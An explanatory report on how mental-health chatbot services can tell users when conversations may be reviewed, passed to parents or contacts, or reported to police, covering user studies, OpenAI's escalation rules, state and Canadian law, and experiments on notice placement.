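# Telling users when a mental-health chatbot may report or escalate: signup notices, reminders in the conversation, layered summaries and labels

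## What a confidentiality notice is and the forms it can take

A confidentiality notice is a statement to the users of a service about who may learn what they tell it, and when. Doctors, lawyers and therapists have long given such notices, often aloud. Chatbots (programs that hold a conversation in writing or speech) now need them too, because people use them to talk about depression, grief or thoughts of suicide, and some of the companies that run them may escalate a conversation, which means taking it beyond the user and the software. An employee may read it, or the company may alert a parent or a contact the user has named, or call the police.

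A confidentiality notice is meant to tell users about an escalation rule while they can still decide what to say, rather than leave them to learn of it when an officer arrives at their door. It is hard to design a notice that people take in. Researchers have studied notices for years, but most of their experiments concern data collection by ordinary apps, so we can only infer how the results apply to mental-health chatbots.

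### The therapist's promise and its limits

A therapist promises confidentiality with exceptions, usually for danger to the client or somebody else, abuse of a child or other vulnerable person, and court orders, though the details vary with local law. In the United States, the ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA), as amended in 2010, gives psychologists a primary obligation to protect confidential information. They must discuss the limits of that protection at the outset, unless this is not feasible or is contraindicated, and again as new circumstances warrant. They may disclose information without consent only where the law requires it, or where the law allows it for a valid purpose such as protecting the client or others from harm, consulting a colleague, or collecting an unpaid fee. The code does not list abuse reports or court orders, which fall under disclosures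 the law requires.

So the client hears the limits of confidentiality before saying anything that could trigger them, and hears them again if circumstances change. The client can also ask "would you have to report it if I told you that…?" and get an answer before going on.

The code binds psychologists, not software companies. The main US law on the privacy of medical records, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), doesn't cover most chatbot services either. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* that HIPAA covers specific health-care providers and their business associates, and most chatbot services are neither. Many companies also present their products as aids to general wellness, which keeps them outside the rules for medical devices. This was the position in 2025, so a designer should check it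 against current law.

A user therefore cannot assume that a chatbot company promises confidentiality, or that any promise has the same exceptions as a therapist's. The company may have more exceptions. OpenAI's 2024 privacy policy, as Kwesi and colleagues describe it, allowed the company to share user data with affiliates, vendors, service providers and law enforcement. A company may also have fewer exceptions, and one that has never undertaken to act when a user is in danger may do nothing. Users may expect secrecy and be visited by the police, or expect someone to step in when nobody is reading their messages.

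### What users believe

The best direct evidence on what people assume comes from Kwesi and colleagues, who interviewed 21 American adults in August and September 2024. All of them used a general-purpose chatbot, most often ChatGPT, for mental-health support at least once a month. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online panel of paid research participants, and kept the word "privacy" out of the recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes, and the interviewers asked how and why people used the chatbot before raising privacy.

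Seven of the 21 participants believed that HIPAA or similar health rules covered their conversations. One woman's therapists had always had her sign confidentiality papers, so she assumed that the ChatGPT terms she had clicked through contained the same thing. A man assumed that a chatbot with a database of research must also have the procedures and laws that go with it. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they wrote. Thirteen never read privacy policies, and five had tried to. Kwesi and colleagues argue that participants mistook the chatbot's human-like empathy for human-like accountability. The quotations fit this explanation well enough, but an interview study cannot establish the cause.

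Interviews with 21 people can show that a misconception exists and how people arrive at it, but not how common it is. That is still valuable to a designer, because it identifies a belief the notice has to correct. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of users, seven out of 21 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 17% to 55%. The participants were regular users who had signed up to a research panel, all in one country, and they described their own habits from memory. The interviews were also semi-structured, so a participant who never mentioned HIPAA may still have held the belief.

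A larger gap for this report is that the paper contains no finding on whether participants expected the company to alert a relative or call the police. They worried about employers and insurers (13 of 21 raised unwanted sharing of this kind) and about hackers (five). The closest evidence is in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an interview study that shares two authors with the earlier one. It cites previous research in which users did not recognise everyone with access to their data, including internal staff who review conversations for safety, which is the mildest form of escalation.

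Nine of the participants Kwesi and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to detect talk of mental health and respond with a privacy prompt or an option to keep the conversation only briefly. One proposed the wording "This is private. Do you want to proceed?" That prompt would be false on a service that escalates. The participants were asking for protection, but a notice about escalation has to include information that some of them would not welcome. It also has to overcome people's habit of assuming that a privacy notice means their information is protected. Kwesi and colleagues cite surveys by Joseph Turow in which 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other sites and companies. If that habit carries over to chatbots, a page headed "Confidentiality" will reassure people who have not read it.

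### The choices open to a designer

A privacy policy is one way of giving notice, and a poor one. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, called it only a starting point (Spice, 2016, *Better Design Improves Understanding of Online Privacy Notices*). *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* (Schaub, Balebako and colleagues, 2015) surveys the research on notices and sorts the options along four dimensions. The dimensions and options in the table come from that paper, but the chatbot examples are new.

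| Dimension | What the designer decides | Options | Example in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the notice appears | At setup, just in time, context-dependent, periodic, persistent, on demand | A line appears when a user begins to write about self-harm |
| Channel | The route by which it reaches the user | Primary (the product itself), secondary (another medium), public (such as a sign on a wall) | The company emails the escalation rules to each new user |
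| Modality | The form it takes | Visual, auditory, haptic (such as a vibration), machine-readable | A voice chatbot speaks the notice aloud |
| Control | What the user can or must do in response | Blocking, non-blocking, decoupled | The chat pauses until the user taps a button |

Timing is the part of the scheme that needs the most care when applied to mental-health chatbots. In the definitions that the Brazilian university UFSC publishes for the scheme, a just-in-time notice appears at the moment of a data practice, when a company collects, uses or shares information. A context-dependent notice responds to a change in the user's situation, such as a new location. This distinction is clear for a location-tracking app but awkward for escalation, where the practice that matters to the user is sharing. A notice at the moment of sharing comes too late because the user has already disclosed the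 information. To be useful, a notice has to appear at the moment of collection, while the user can still hold back.

*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) summarises the advice on where to show notices as a preference for the primary channel, the one the person is already using, where possible, since a separate website pulls people away from what they were doing. In mental health, using a separate channel could also breach the user's confidence, for example if an email about suicide and the police were open on a shared family computer.

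Escalation differs most from ordinary data collection on the dimension of control. A phone user can refuse an app access to the camera and still use the app. A user of a mental-health chatbot may have no such setting, and the only choice may be whether to speak. Korka and colleagues reproduce a Microsoft team's principles for security warnings, which include interrupting people only when they absolutely need to be involved and can realistically make a better-informed choice. By that standard, a blocking screen has to give the user something to decide, such as whether to go on or whether to call a confidential helpline first. *A Design Space for Privacy Choices* (Feng, Yao and Sadeh, 2021) extends the control dimension into a scheme of its own and cites earlier research finding that people feel more violated when they learn of a data practice and can do nothing about it. This suggests still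 giving the notice, but pairing it with at least one thing the user can do.

### The four formats

A service shows a signup notice once, before first use. In the design space's terms, the notice has setup timing and normally uses the primary channel. It is often blocking, meaning the user must tap something to continue. Of the forms of notice, it is the most similar to the therapist's opening statement.

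A contextual reminder, which researchers call a just-in-time notice, appears in the conversation when a sensitive disclosure begins. According to Spice, Schaub gave the example of a phone that alerts its owner when an app tries to open the contact list. He expected this alert to work better than a mention at installation. A phone can detect that event easily, but a chatbot company's software has to infer from a user's words that a sensitive disclosure has begun, and it will sometimes be wrong.

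A layered notice is a short summary with fuller detail one or more steps behind it, usually behind a link. In design-space terms, the summary can have any timing and the detail is available on demand. Schaub's (2019) slides, *designing effective privacy protections that meet users' needs*, list layering and making use of the design space as separate recommendations.

A label is a table or set of icons with the same fields for every product, like the nutrition panel on packaged food. It is a visual notice, but a company can also publish the same fields in machine-readable form. Labels are particularly useful for comparing products. If the companies behind two chatbots both used the label, someone choosing between them could check the same row on each to see which company contacts the police.

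These four forms can be combined, since signup notices and contextual reminders are defined by when they appear, and layered notices and labels by their length and arrangement. A company could show a layered notice at signup, reuse its top line as a contextual reminder, and put a label in the app store. Korka and colleagues report that Schaub and co-authors argued in later work for such combinations, adding just-in-time and multi-layered notices to the long policy that lawyers need.

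Cao and colleagues make the separation explicit. After interviewing 21 users of generative AI in 2025, they asked 20 of them to sketch the privacy information they would like to see, and sorted the sketches by several dimensions, including timing and what they call granularity, the amount of detail. In general the participants wanted a brief summary before they adopted a tool, and fine detail and controls afterwards. These are stated preferences, as Cao and colleagues stress, and nobody in the study used a working version. (Their labels for timing also differ from Schaub's. They file just-in-time notices under "one-time", together with signup notices, and keep "repeated" for things like a warning at every launch. Anyone comparing the two papers should watch for that.)

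Separating a notice's timing from its length also helps in interpreting experiments. If a one-line reminder does better than a two-page signup notice, the reason could be its timing or its brevity, and a researcher cannot tell which from that comparison alone.

### What it means for a notice to work

Designers and researchers use "effective" for at least four outcomes. Recall is whether a user can later repeat what the notice said. Comprehension is whether the user can correctly predict what the service would do in a given situation. Changed behaviour is what people do differently because of the notice, such as saying less, naming an emergency contact or choosing another product. Friction is the time the notice takes, the interruption it causes and the extent to which it makes people stop using the service.

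Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing that a privacy option exists and understanding what follows from choosing it. As for friction, Kwesi and colleagues cite research in which consumers quickly gave up protective technology once it required extra effort. They expect this problem to be worse in mental health, where a protective step can interfere with the empathetic conversation the user came for.

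An invented chatbot, the example service, has four escalation rules. Under one of them, an employee reads the conversation whenever a user describes a plan to end their life. At signup the company shows a single line: "We may review conversations that raise safety concerns." A week later a user repeats that line almost word for word, so her recall is excellent. But when a researcher asks what would happen if she described such a plan, she says the program would scan her message and display a helpline number, and that no person would ever see it. She took "review" to mean something automatic, so she did not comprehend the rule that matters most. The notice caused negligible friction because it took two seconds to read. It also did not change her behaviour, which the company might easily mistake for informed acceptance.

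Suppose the company rewrites the line as "If you tell us you plan to end your life, one of our staff will read this conversation," and shows it as a blocking screen when a user starts to write about suicide. More users would probably predict the outcome correctly. Some would close the app before finishing what they had been working up to saying. Others might be alarmed and stop mentioning things no rule covers, such as their insomnia or their divorce. The company couldn't tell from its logs whether a user who went quiet had understood the rule and chosen not to speak, or had misunderstood it and been frightened off.

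## Working out what the notice has to say

Before choosing a format, a designer has to find out what the company does with a worrying conversation. This can take some digging. OpenAI, for instance, has spread its public rules for ChatGPT over several blog posts, a policy written for police forces and a letter to a Canadian minister. For each escalation rule, the designer should write down five things:

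- the trigger, meaning what a user has to write for the rule to apply
- who reviews the conversation (software, an employee, an outside contractor)
- who may be told, such as a parent, a named contact or the police
- what that person receives, from a bare request to check in up to a full transcript
- what the service will not do

The last item is easy to forget because it describes something that never happens. But users who expect a rescue need to know if nobody will come, and those who fear the police need to know when the company won't call them. If any of the five items is missing, the designer has to ask for it. Otherwise users will rely on what they already believe, and some believe that a chatbot keeps secrets the way a therapist does.

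### ChatGPT, rule by rule

OpenAI set out its main rules in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). OpenAI said that software picks out users who seem to be planning to harm others and sends their conversations to a small trained team, which can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to somebody else, the company "may refer it to law enforcement". In cases of self-harm, ChatGPT would instead point the user to a helpline, and OpenAI was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for users' privacy.

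OpenAI's rule on contacting the police took up a few sentences in a long post about mental distress. Al-Sibai, a journalist at the news site Futurism, said it was buried and reported that people were incensed. The post also left out things users would want to know. In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, a German news report, heise online asked whether OpenAI scans every chat, including those of paying subscribers, and which country's police it would contact.

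A later case answers part of the second question. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Few users in Brazil would take "law enforcement" to mean a US federal agency, or guess that investigators might see only the user's side of a conversation.

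Parents are a separate group of recipients. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in autumn 2025, let a parent link an account to a teenager's but not read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company may notify parents in rare cases, when its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, and gives them only the information they need to support the teenager's safety. OpenAI has since begun alerting parents when it deactivates a linked account over violent threats. It also plans to tell them when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* (October 2026).

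OpenAI plans to contact the authorities about a minor in imminent danger if it cannot reach the parents, according to a quotation in aggregoctt's *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, a secondhand account. A notice telling all users "we do not report self-harm to the police" might therefore be false for those under 18.

A rule can also fail in practice. CNA cites a report by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that when teenagers talked to ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, their parents often got the warning late or not at all. A notice promising an alert would mislead those families even if they understood it well. The designer should ask for test results as well as the written rule.

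Governments can also ask for chats. OpenAI's policy on such requests (OpenAI, 2026) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its US company, which serves most users, requires a warrant or equivalent before handing over the content of chats, but a subpoena can be enough for other account information. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, the company may disclose data without legal process if it believes this is necessary to prevent the harm. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. From January to June 2026 it received 28, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

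### What changed after Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February to explain why OpenAI had not told the police. Software had flagged the account and human reviewers had considered reporting it, but they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

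O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, the means or the timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the same account to the police, so conversations that led to a ban in June 2025 could have led to a police report eight months later. She also wrote that the revision had been under way for several months, so the rules for users had begun to change before the letter made this public.

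OpenAI changed the wording again in April 2026. In August 2025 it had written that it "may refer" a case if there was an imminent threat of "serious physical harm". In the April 2026 post it wrote "we notify law enforcement" when there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The new wording drops both "serious" and "may". An outsider can't tell whether this reflects a stricter practice or just looser drafting, but a designer inside the company could find out, and would need to before copying either version into a notice.

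On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. As Rijo points out, it gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests and no figure for earlier quarters. O'Leary had put ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, so this comes to roughly one referral per million users in the quarter, or fewer. (The chance is obviously much higher for someone who writes about attacking people.)

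OpenAI also lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, or about 73 a quarter. The periods differ, and another 620 requests sought information other than content. Still, OpenAI seems to volunteer information to the police more often than governments request content. A notice that mentioned only court orders would leave out voluntary disclosure, the more common route.

The table puts these rules into the five-part form.

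| Trigger | Who reviews | Who may be told | What they receive | What OpenAI does not do or promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult writes about suicide or self-harm | Software, and trained staff before any alert | Nobody, unless the user has nominated a contact | A brief alert without chat details | In 2025 it was "currently" not telling police; the April 2026 post neither repeats nor withdraws this |
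| A teenager with a linked account shows acute distress | Software, then trained staff | Parents | What they need to support the teenager's safety | It does not give parents the conversations |
| A user seems likely to harm others | Software, then trained staff, then a deeper investigation | Police | Not stated in the 2025 or April 2026 post | It does not promise to tell the user |
| A government demands data | OpenAI, which checks that the demand is valid | The agency that asked | The data specified in the demand | It does not promise advance notice where the law forbids it, or in emergencies |
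| An agency makes an emergency request | OpenAI, case by case | The agency that asked | Data OpenAI believes necessary to prevent death or serious injury | It may not tell the user beforehand |

(The nominated contact comes from an optional feature that OpenAI described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).)

The gap in the police row matters most to users, because they cannot tell whether an officer would receive one message, the whole conversation or months of history.

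Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a rule on government requests much like OpenAI's. It tells users about a request for their data except when it believes the law forbids this or in extraordinary situations, such as an emergency with an imminent risk of serious harm. OpenAI also says it will tell the user once a legal ban on doing so expires. Both commitments cover only government requests, not reports that the companies make on their own initiative, so a short notice reading "we'll tell you if the authorities ask for your data" could lead users to expect a warning before a police referral.

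### Thresholds that are vague and keep moving

"Imminent and credible" has no fixed meaning that a user could apply to a message before sending it. Somebody has to judge how soon an attack might happen and whether the user means it, usually from text alone. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that the police knew the Tumbler Ridge shooter well, had made several mental-health calls to her home and had seized firearms there. OpenAI knew only what was in the chats. Two careful reviewers could disagree about the same conversation, and a user trying to predict their decision has even less information.

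If OpenAI had told users in 2025, "We call the police only if you tell us whom you will attack, how and when," they could have predicted when it would call the police. But the sentence would have become false once the company decided that a case might need none of those details, and anyone who still remembered it would have been worse informed than someone who had read nothing. A vaguer notice, "We may share conversations where necessary for safety," would have stayed true, but users would have learned almost nothing from it about the conversation they were about to have.

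Other parts of an escalation policy change besides its thresholds. Between August 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI introduced or announced parental alerts for distress, looser police criteria, nominated contacts, parental alerts for accounts deactivated over violence, and parental notice of paused accounts. Each of these five changes would have required someone to rewrite the notice.

A designer can limit the damage by making the notice exact about who may be told and what they receive, since the company chooses these and knows when it changes them. For the threshold, the notice can state that a person decides, and give one example that would clearly lead to a report and one that clearly would not. The notice should be dated. If a change means the company will report more conversations, it should tell existing users before the change takes effect, because they are still relying on the old rule.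 Nobody has tested this approach on escalation notices, and users may mistake the examples for the whole rule.

### How much of the standard to publish

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that AI companies should have to disclose their safety policies in full, including the standards for taking a case beyond a flag or a ban. They would also have to publish yearly totals of disclosures to government and police. If the published standards turn out to be too strict, he says, the government can then develop uniform ones. He observes that a cabinet minister had to meet OpenAI's executives to find out what their policies were. Geist prefers disclosure to the law some called for after Tumbler Ridge, which would make AI companies report worrying chats. He argues that a duty to report would encourage companies to watch their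 users more closely, and that a low threshold could expose people to police investigations "or worse".

The argument is strong but limited. Emily Laidlaw, a specialist in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said in Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that every AI company sets its own policy on when to inform the police. Users therefore can't assume that one chatbot follows the same policy as another, and designers can't copy a competitor's notice. But Geist is mostly concerned with public accountability. A full policy on a website lets journalists and regulators judge the company, but most users will never open it.

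Companies have some real reasons to withhold detail. If a company published the exact patterns its software looks for, a person planning an attack could avoid them. This worry is realistic, since O'Leary acknowledged that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. Disclosing details of a particular referral could also harm an investigation, and companies may want to protect trade secrets.

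None of these reasons justifies hiding the rule itself. Ordinary users benefit greatly from knowing that staff may call the police about a credible threat, while attackers gain little from it. The company can keep its detection methods private and still tell users who may be alerted, what kinds of disclosure lead to an alert and what information the recipients would receive.

Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* raises a different objection, that companies made to publish their criteria for contacting the police will take this as encouragement to report sensitive chats. The police might then receive private conversations that they would otherwise have needed a judge's authorisation to obtain. A company is free to publish criteria under which it reports very little. But it will look bad if it fails to report someone who met those criteria and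 then hurts people, so the safer course would be to report more. There is no evidence yet on how strong this effect is.

### What the law requires

Several US states now regulate what chatbot companies tell users. Utah's law is the most relevant because it deals specifically with mental-health chatbots. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires the supplier to make the chatbot disclose that it is an AI and not a human before the user can access its features, at the start of a conversation if the user has been away for seven days, and whenever the user asks.

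New York, Connecticut, Washington and California regulate "companion chatbots", roughly systems that keep up a human-like relationship over many conversations. Some mental-health products may fall into this category. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describe these states' requirements. National Law Review covers Colorado's law, which is aimed mainly at psychotherapists who use AI.

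| State and date in force | What the company or therapist must disclose | When | Crisis protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, 7 May 2025 | The chatbot is an AI | Before access, after seven days away, when asked | Only as part of an optional legal defence |
| New York, 5 November 2025 | The chatbot is not human | At the start (no more than once a day required) and every three hours | Detect suicidal talk and refer to a crisis service |
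| California, 1 January 2026 | The chatbot is an AI, if users could be misled; it may not suit minors | For known minors, a break reminder every three hours | Prevent suicide and self-harm content, refer to helplines, publish the protocol |
| Colorado, 12 August 2026 | Exempt wellness tools: not a substitute for clinical care. Therapists: that AI will record or transcribe a session, and why | Therapists: in advance, with written consent | None described |
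| Connecticut, 1 October 2026 | The chatbot is not human | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | None described |
| Washington, 1 January 2027 | The chatbot is not human | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | Detect suicidal talk and refer to a crisis service |

Other proposals follow the same pattern with shorter intervals. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to mental health chatbots* (2026), a bill introduced in February, copies most of Utah's text and adds a requirement to remind users every 30 minutes that they are talking to an AI.

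The state rules mostly concern whether the user is talking to a machine and what the machine does in a crisis. A company could make every disclosure in the table without telling users that an employee might read their conversations or that it might call the police.

The crisis rules may add to what a confidentiality notice has to cover. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that detecting suicidal talk may require operators to monitor conversations and keep chat logs containing sensitive inferences about users. California also requires operators to send yearly reports to its Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, though these must not contain users' personal information.

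Utah comes close to requiring more. It defines a mental-health chatbot partly by how similar its conversations are to "confidential communications" with a licensed therapist, but it does not require the supplier to explain how the chatbot's confidentiality differs. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), the bill that created these rules, also offers suppliers a defence against certain licensing claims. To use it, a supplier must keep documentation of how it shares data and file a policy describing, among many other things, how it ensures that users understand the chatbot's "intended purpose, capabilities, and limitations". A regulator could read "limitations" to include the limits of confidentiality, but the bill doesn't say so, and a supplier that doesn't want the defence can ignore the procedure.

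Colorado has the most demanding standard of consent. A therapist who wants to use AI to record or transcribe a session needs the client's unambiguous written agreement, and accepting general terms of use that mix AI with unrelated matters doesn't count. The rule doesn't cover people who talk directly to a chatbot, but it is still a useful benchmark for anyone considering disclosing escalation rules only deep in the terms of use.

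Outside chatbot law, Article 13 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to tell people which recipients, or what kinds of recipients, will get their data. A company can usually meet that duty with a line in its privacy policy.

The clearest exception to the pattern is Canada's Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act. In the text published by Parliament, section 55 would require chatbot operators to publish accessible user guidelines describing how they deal with users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or others. An operator that responds by sending the chat to a reviewer would presumably have to mention this in the guidelines. Section 58 would require each operator to submit a "digital safety plan" to a new regulator, including any criteria it uses to decide whether to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously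 injure another person. The plan would also list how many notifications the operator made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The operator would have to publish the plan on the service in an easy-to-read format.

The public version would omit the circumstances of each notification and anything else about notifications that could prejudice a criminal investigation. It could also omit trade secrets and confidential technical information.

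Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, welcomes these provisions, which follow the approach he had argued for. The bill would not require companies to report anyone, though a review after five years would consider whether it should. He also notes that the bill's definition depends on what a system can do, so it would probably cover general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Even so, C-34 would not guarantee a confidentiality notice. The police criteria concern harm to other people, so a company would not have to include in the plan its criteria for calling the police about suicidal users. It would not have to include criteria for alerting parents or named contacts either, and sections 55 and 58 do not require operators to show users the rules before they start talking. According to GALA's legal commentary *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, the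 new regulator could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police. That would give companies another reason to revise their criteria.

C-34 is not law. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee was hearing witnesses, and according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass* (2026), the bill still had to pass both the House and the Senate. As of 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca expected changes to the bill (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

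### The example service's rules

The example service is simpler than ChatGPT. Its company has four rules, which stay the same here so that readers can compare different notices about the same content.

| Rule | Trigger | Who reviews | Who may be told | What they receive | What the company will not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | A user talks about suicide, without signs of serious danger | Software, which shows a helpline card | Nobody | Nothing | Have a person read the chat |
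| (b) | A serious self-harm concern, such as a plan to end one's life | A trained employee | A contact the user has named, if the employee decides to alert them | A message that the user may be at risk, without the chat | Call the police |
| (c) | A credible threat to another person | A trained employee | The police, if the employee decides to call | The relevant messages and the user's account details | Promise to warn the user first |
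| (d) | A court orders the company to hand over chats | The company's lawyers | Whoever the order names | The chats that the order covers, on any subject | Ask the user's permission |

Writing the rules side by side makes it easier to see problems that are hard to spot in each rule alone. Under rule (a) the company tells nobody, but under rule (d) a court could still order it to produce the same chat in a custody dispute two years later. "Nobody will see this" would therefore be false on the helpline card, and "we won't alert anyone about this chat" would be closer to the truth. Under rule (b), if the user hasn't named a contact, an employee reads about the plan and then has nobody to alert. People who count on being rescued would want to know this at signup, when they can still add a name.

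Rule (c) has the same difficulty as OpenAI's threshold. A draft that follows the recipe above might read: "If you threaten to hurt someone and our staff believe you may do it soon, they can give your messages and account details to the police, even if you haven't named the person or a date. Being furious with your brother is not enough." The last sentence is meant to reassure people who would otherwise stop talking about their families. It is also the riskiest, because a user could be furious with his brother and also mean to hurt him, and the company would have to be sure its reviewers apply the rule as written.

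Some of these rules may not be lawful everywhere. Utah forbids suppliers of mental-health chatbots to share what users write, or health information that identifies them, with any third party. The listed exceptions cover health-care providers (with the user's consent), health plans (at the user's request) and contractors that help run the chatbot, but not friends or the police. Read literally, the law seems to rule out the alert in (b) and the voluntary police report in (c) for users in Utah, though other laws may permit or require some disclosures. The company needs a lawyer's answer before the designer writes about either rule, and it may need a separate notice for Utah.

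## Giving the notice once, at signup

Someone creating an account with a mental-health chatbot hasn't told the company anything yet. If she learns then that staff may read some conversations or pass them to the police, she can choose another service, change a setting, or sign up and keep certain subjects for a therapist. If the notice appears once she is writing about suicide, she has already begun to disclose and may be in no state to weigh escalation rules. Suppliers in Utah already need a screen at signup for the AI disclosure that state law requires, and that screen could also explain the escalation rules.

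Some settings also help only if the user chooses them early. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI began to roll out on 7 May 2026, stays inactive until the nominated person accepts an invitation, which they have a week to do, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. If a user first hears about the feature during a crisis and nominates someone then, OpenAI will have nobody to alert until that person accepts. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention non-profit, told the US broadcaster NPR that people in her focus groups wanted to choose such a contact in advance, "while they were thinking clearly". She found the setup simple when she tried it, but thought it might be harder for someone very upset.

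Most people at a signup screen want to get past it. *Randomized study of two different consent procedures on recall* (Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson, Collier and colleagues, 2024) quotes a participant in a Swedish trial of a digital programme for people trying to drink less, who said, "I did not read, I just wanted to get started." Other users won't see why the notice concerns them. Someone who joins ChatGPT in March for help with a CV may not write about suicide until November, and by then the company may have changed its rules. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers* (2025) that conversations can start harmlessly and turn to sensitive topics. At that time people could also use ChatGPT through a limited guest account, and they would never see a notice shown only when someone creates a full account.

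Users aren't always calm at signup, since some download a mental-health app because they are in crisis. Even a calm user can't foresee everything she will want to talk about. According to *Sharing Clinical Notes in Psychotherapy*, consent in psychotherapy is often considered a process rather than a single event, partly on the argument that patients can understand what therapy is only by taking part in it.

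### Where to put the notice

*Bolder is Better* (Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler, 2021) reports the most useful experiment on placement. In January 2020, the researchers invited members of a German online panel to try a new fitness-tracking app and give feedback on it. The app was a mock-up that ran in a laptop or desktop browser. Participants clicked through a welcome screen and four screens about its features (activity tracking, location, voice control and music). They were not told to read anything about privacy, which makes the study more realistic than most. The analysis covers 2,274 people.

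The researchers wrote two notices of about 55 words each. One described benign practices, such as recording activity with the phone's tilt sensor and keeping location data encrypted on the phone. The other described intrusive ones, in which the app listened through the microphone even after the user had closed it, shared locations with advertisers and kept voice recordings on servers in Russia. Each notice appeared in one of three places: behind a link, on a dedicated screen, or in four pieces, each at the bottom of the relevant feature screen. That made six groups, and a seventh saw no notice.

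After some unrelated questions, everyone answered eight multiple-choice questions about what the app did with their data. Each question had five options, so random guessing would produce 1.6 correct answers on average. But the group without a notice did not guess at random. Their answers matched the benign practices 2.80 times out of eight and the intrusive ones only 1.35 times. They assumed that the app behaved decently, so they happened to be right when it did. (The intrusive practices were also rather lurid. Few people would guess that a fitness app keeps a record of their pirated songs.)

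Ebert and colleagues therefore subtracted these baselines from the scores, taking off 2.80 for people who were given the benign notice and 1.35 for those given the intrusive one. The remainder, or net recall, is roughly what people learned from the notice. Without the correction, a notice that tells people what they already believe would appear to work very well. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if its rule were that nobody reads the chats, because many users would answer correctly without having seen the notice.

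| Placement | Net recall out of eight | Average reading time, benign and intrusive | Change in intention to use the app, intrusive practices only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a link | 0.09 | Almost none | None detectable |
| Embedded in feature screens | 1.10 | 1.7 and 3.2 seconds | Down 0.58 on a six-point scale |
| Dedicated screen | 2.24 | 7.8 and 11.2 seconds | Down 1.03 on a six-point scale |

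The link failed because only 16 of the 652 people who could open the notice (2.5%) did so. That is low even for this kind of study. Ebert and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a fifth to a quarter of participants opened a policy link, though they also cite one in which none of 120 did. The researchers had expected the embedded notices to do best, because each stood next to the feature it described, but people skimmed past them. Reading the whole text would have taken about 12 or 13 seconds, so many people with a dedicated screen must have read most of it.

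The dedicated screen was clearly the best of the three, but its results were still poor. With the baseline added back, people who saw intrusive practices on a dedicated screen answered only about four of eight questions correctly a few minutes later. A chatbot user who remembers half of a notice may remember the rule about court orders but forget the one about suicide.

Participants also recalled intrusive practices better than benign ones (a gain of 2.64 points against 1.84 on the dedicated screen), which Ebert and colleagues attribute to surprise. Part of the gap probably arises because scores for benign practices started higher, at 2.80 rather than 1.35, and so could rise by at most 5.20 points rather than 6.65. Participants made 40% of the possible gain for intrusive practices and 35% for benign ones, so surprise may have helped only a little. I would not count on it to make users remember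 an escalation rule.

 Designers of escalation notices have no such result to lean on in any case, because nobody in this study had anything personal at stake.

The experiment has several limits as evidence about chatbots. It measured recall rather than comprehension. The researchers excluded people who rushed through the survey or failed an attention check, who are the people most likely to skip a notice, so real scores may be lower. They also placed the dedicated screen at random at the beginning, middle or end of the tour, so the result shows the value of a separate screen but not of an early one. The embedded notices appeared while people were reading about a feature, not using it, so the experiment did not test contextual reminders. Other experiments have compared notices at installation with notices during use.

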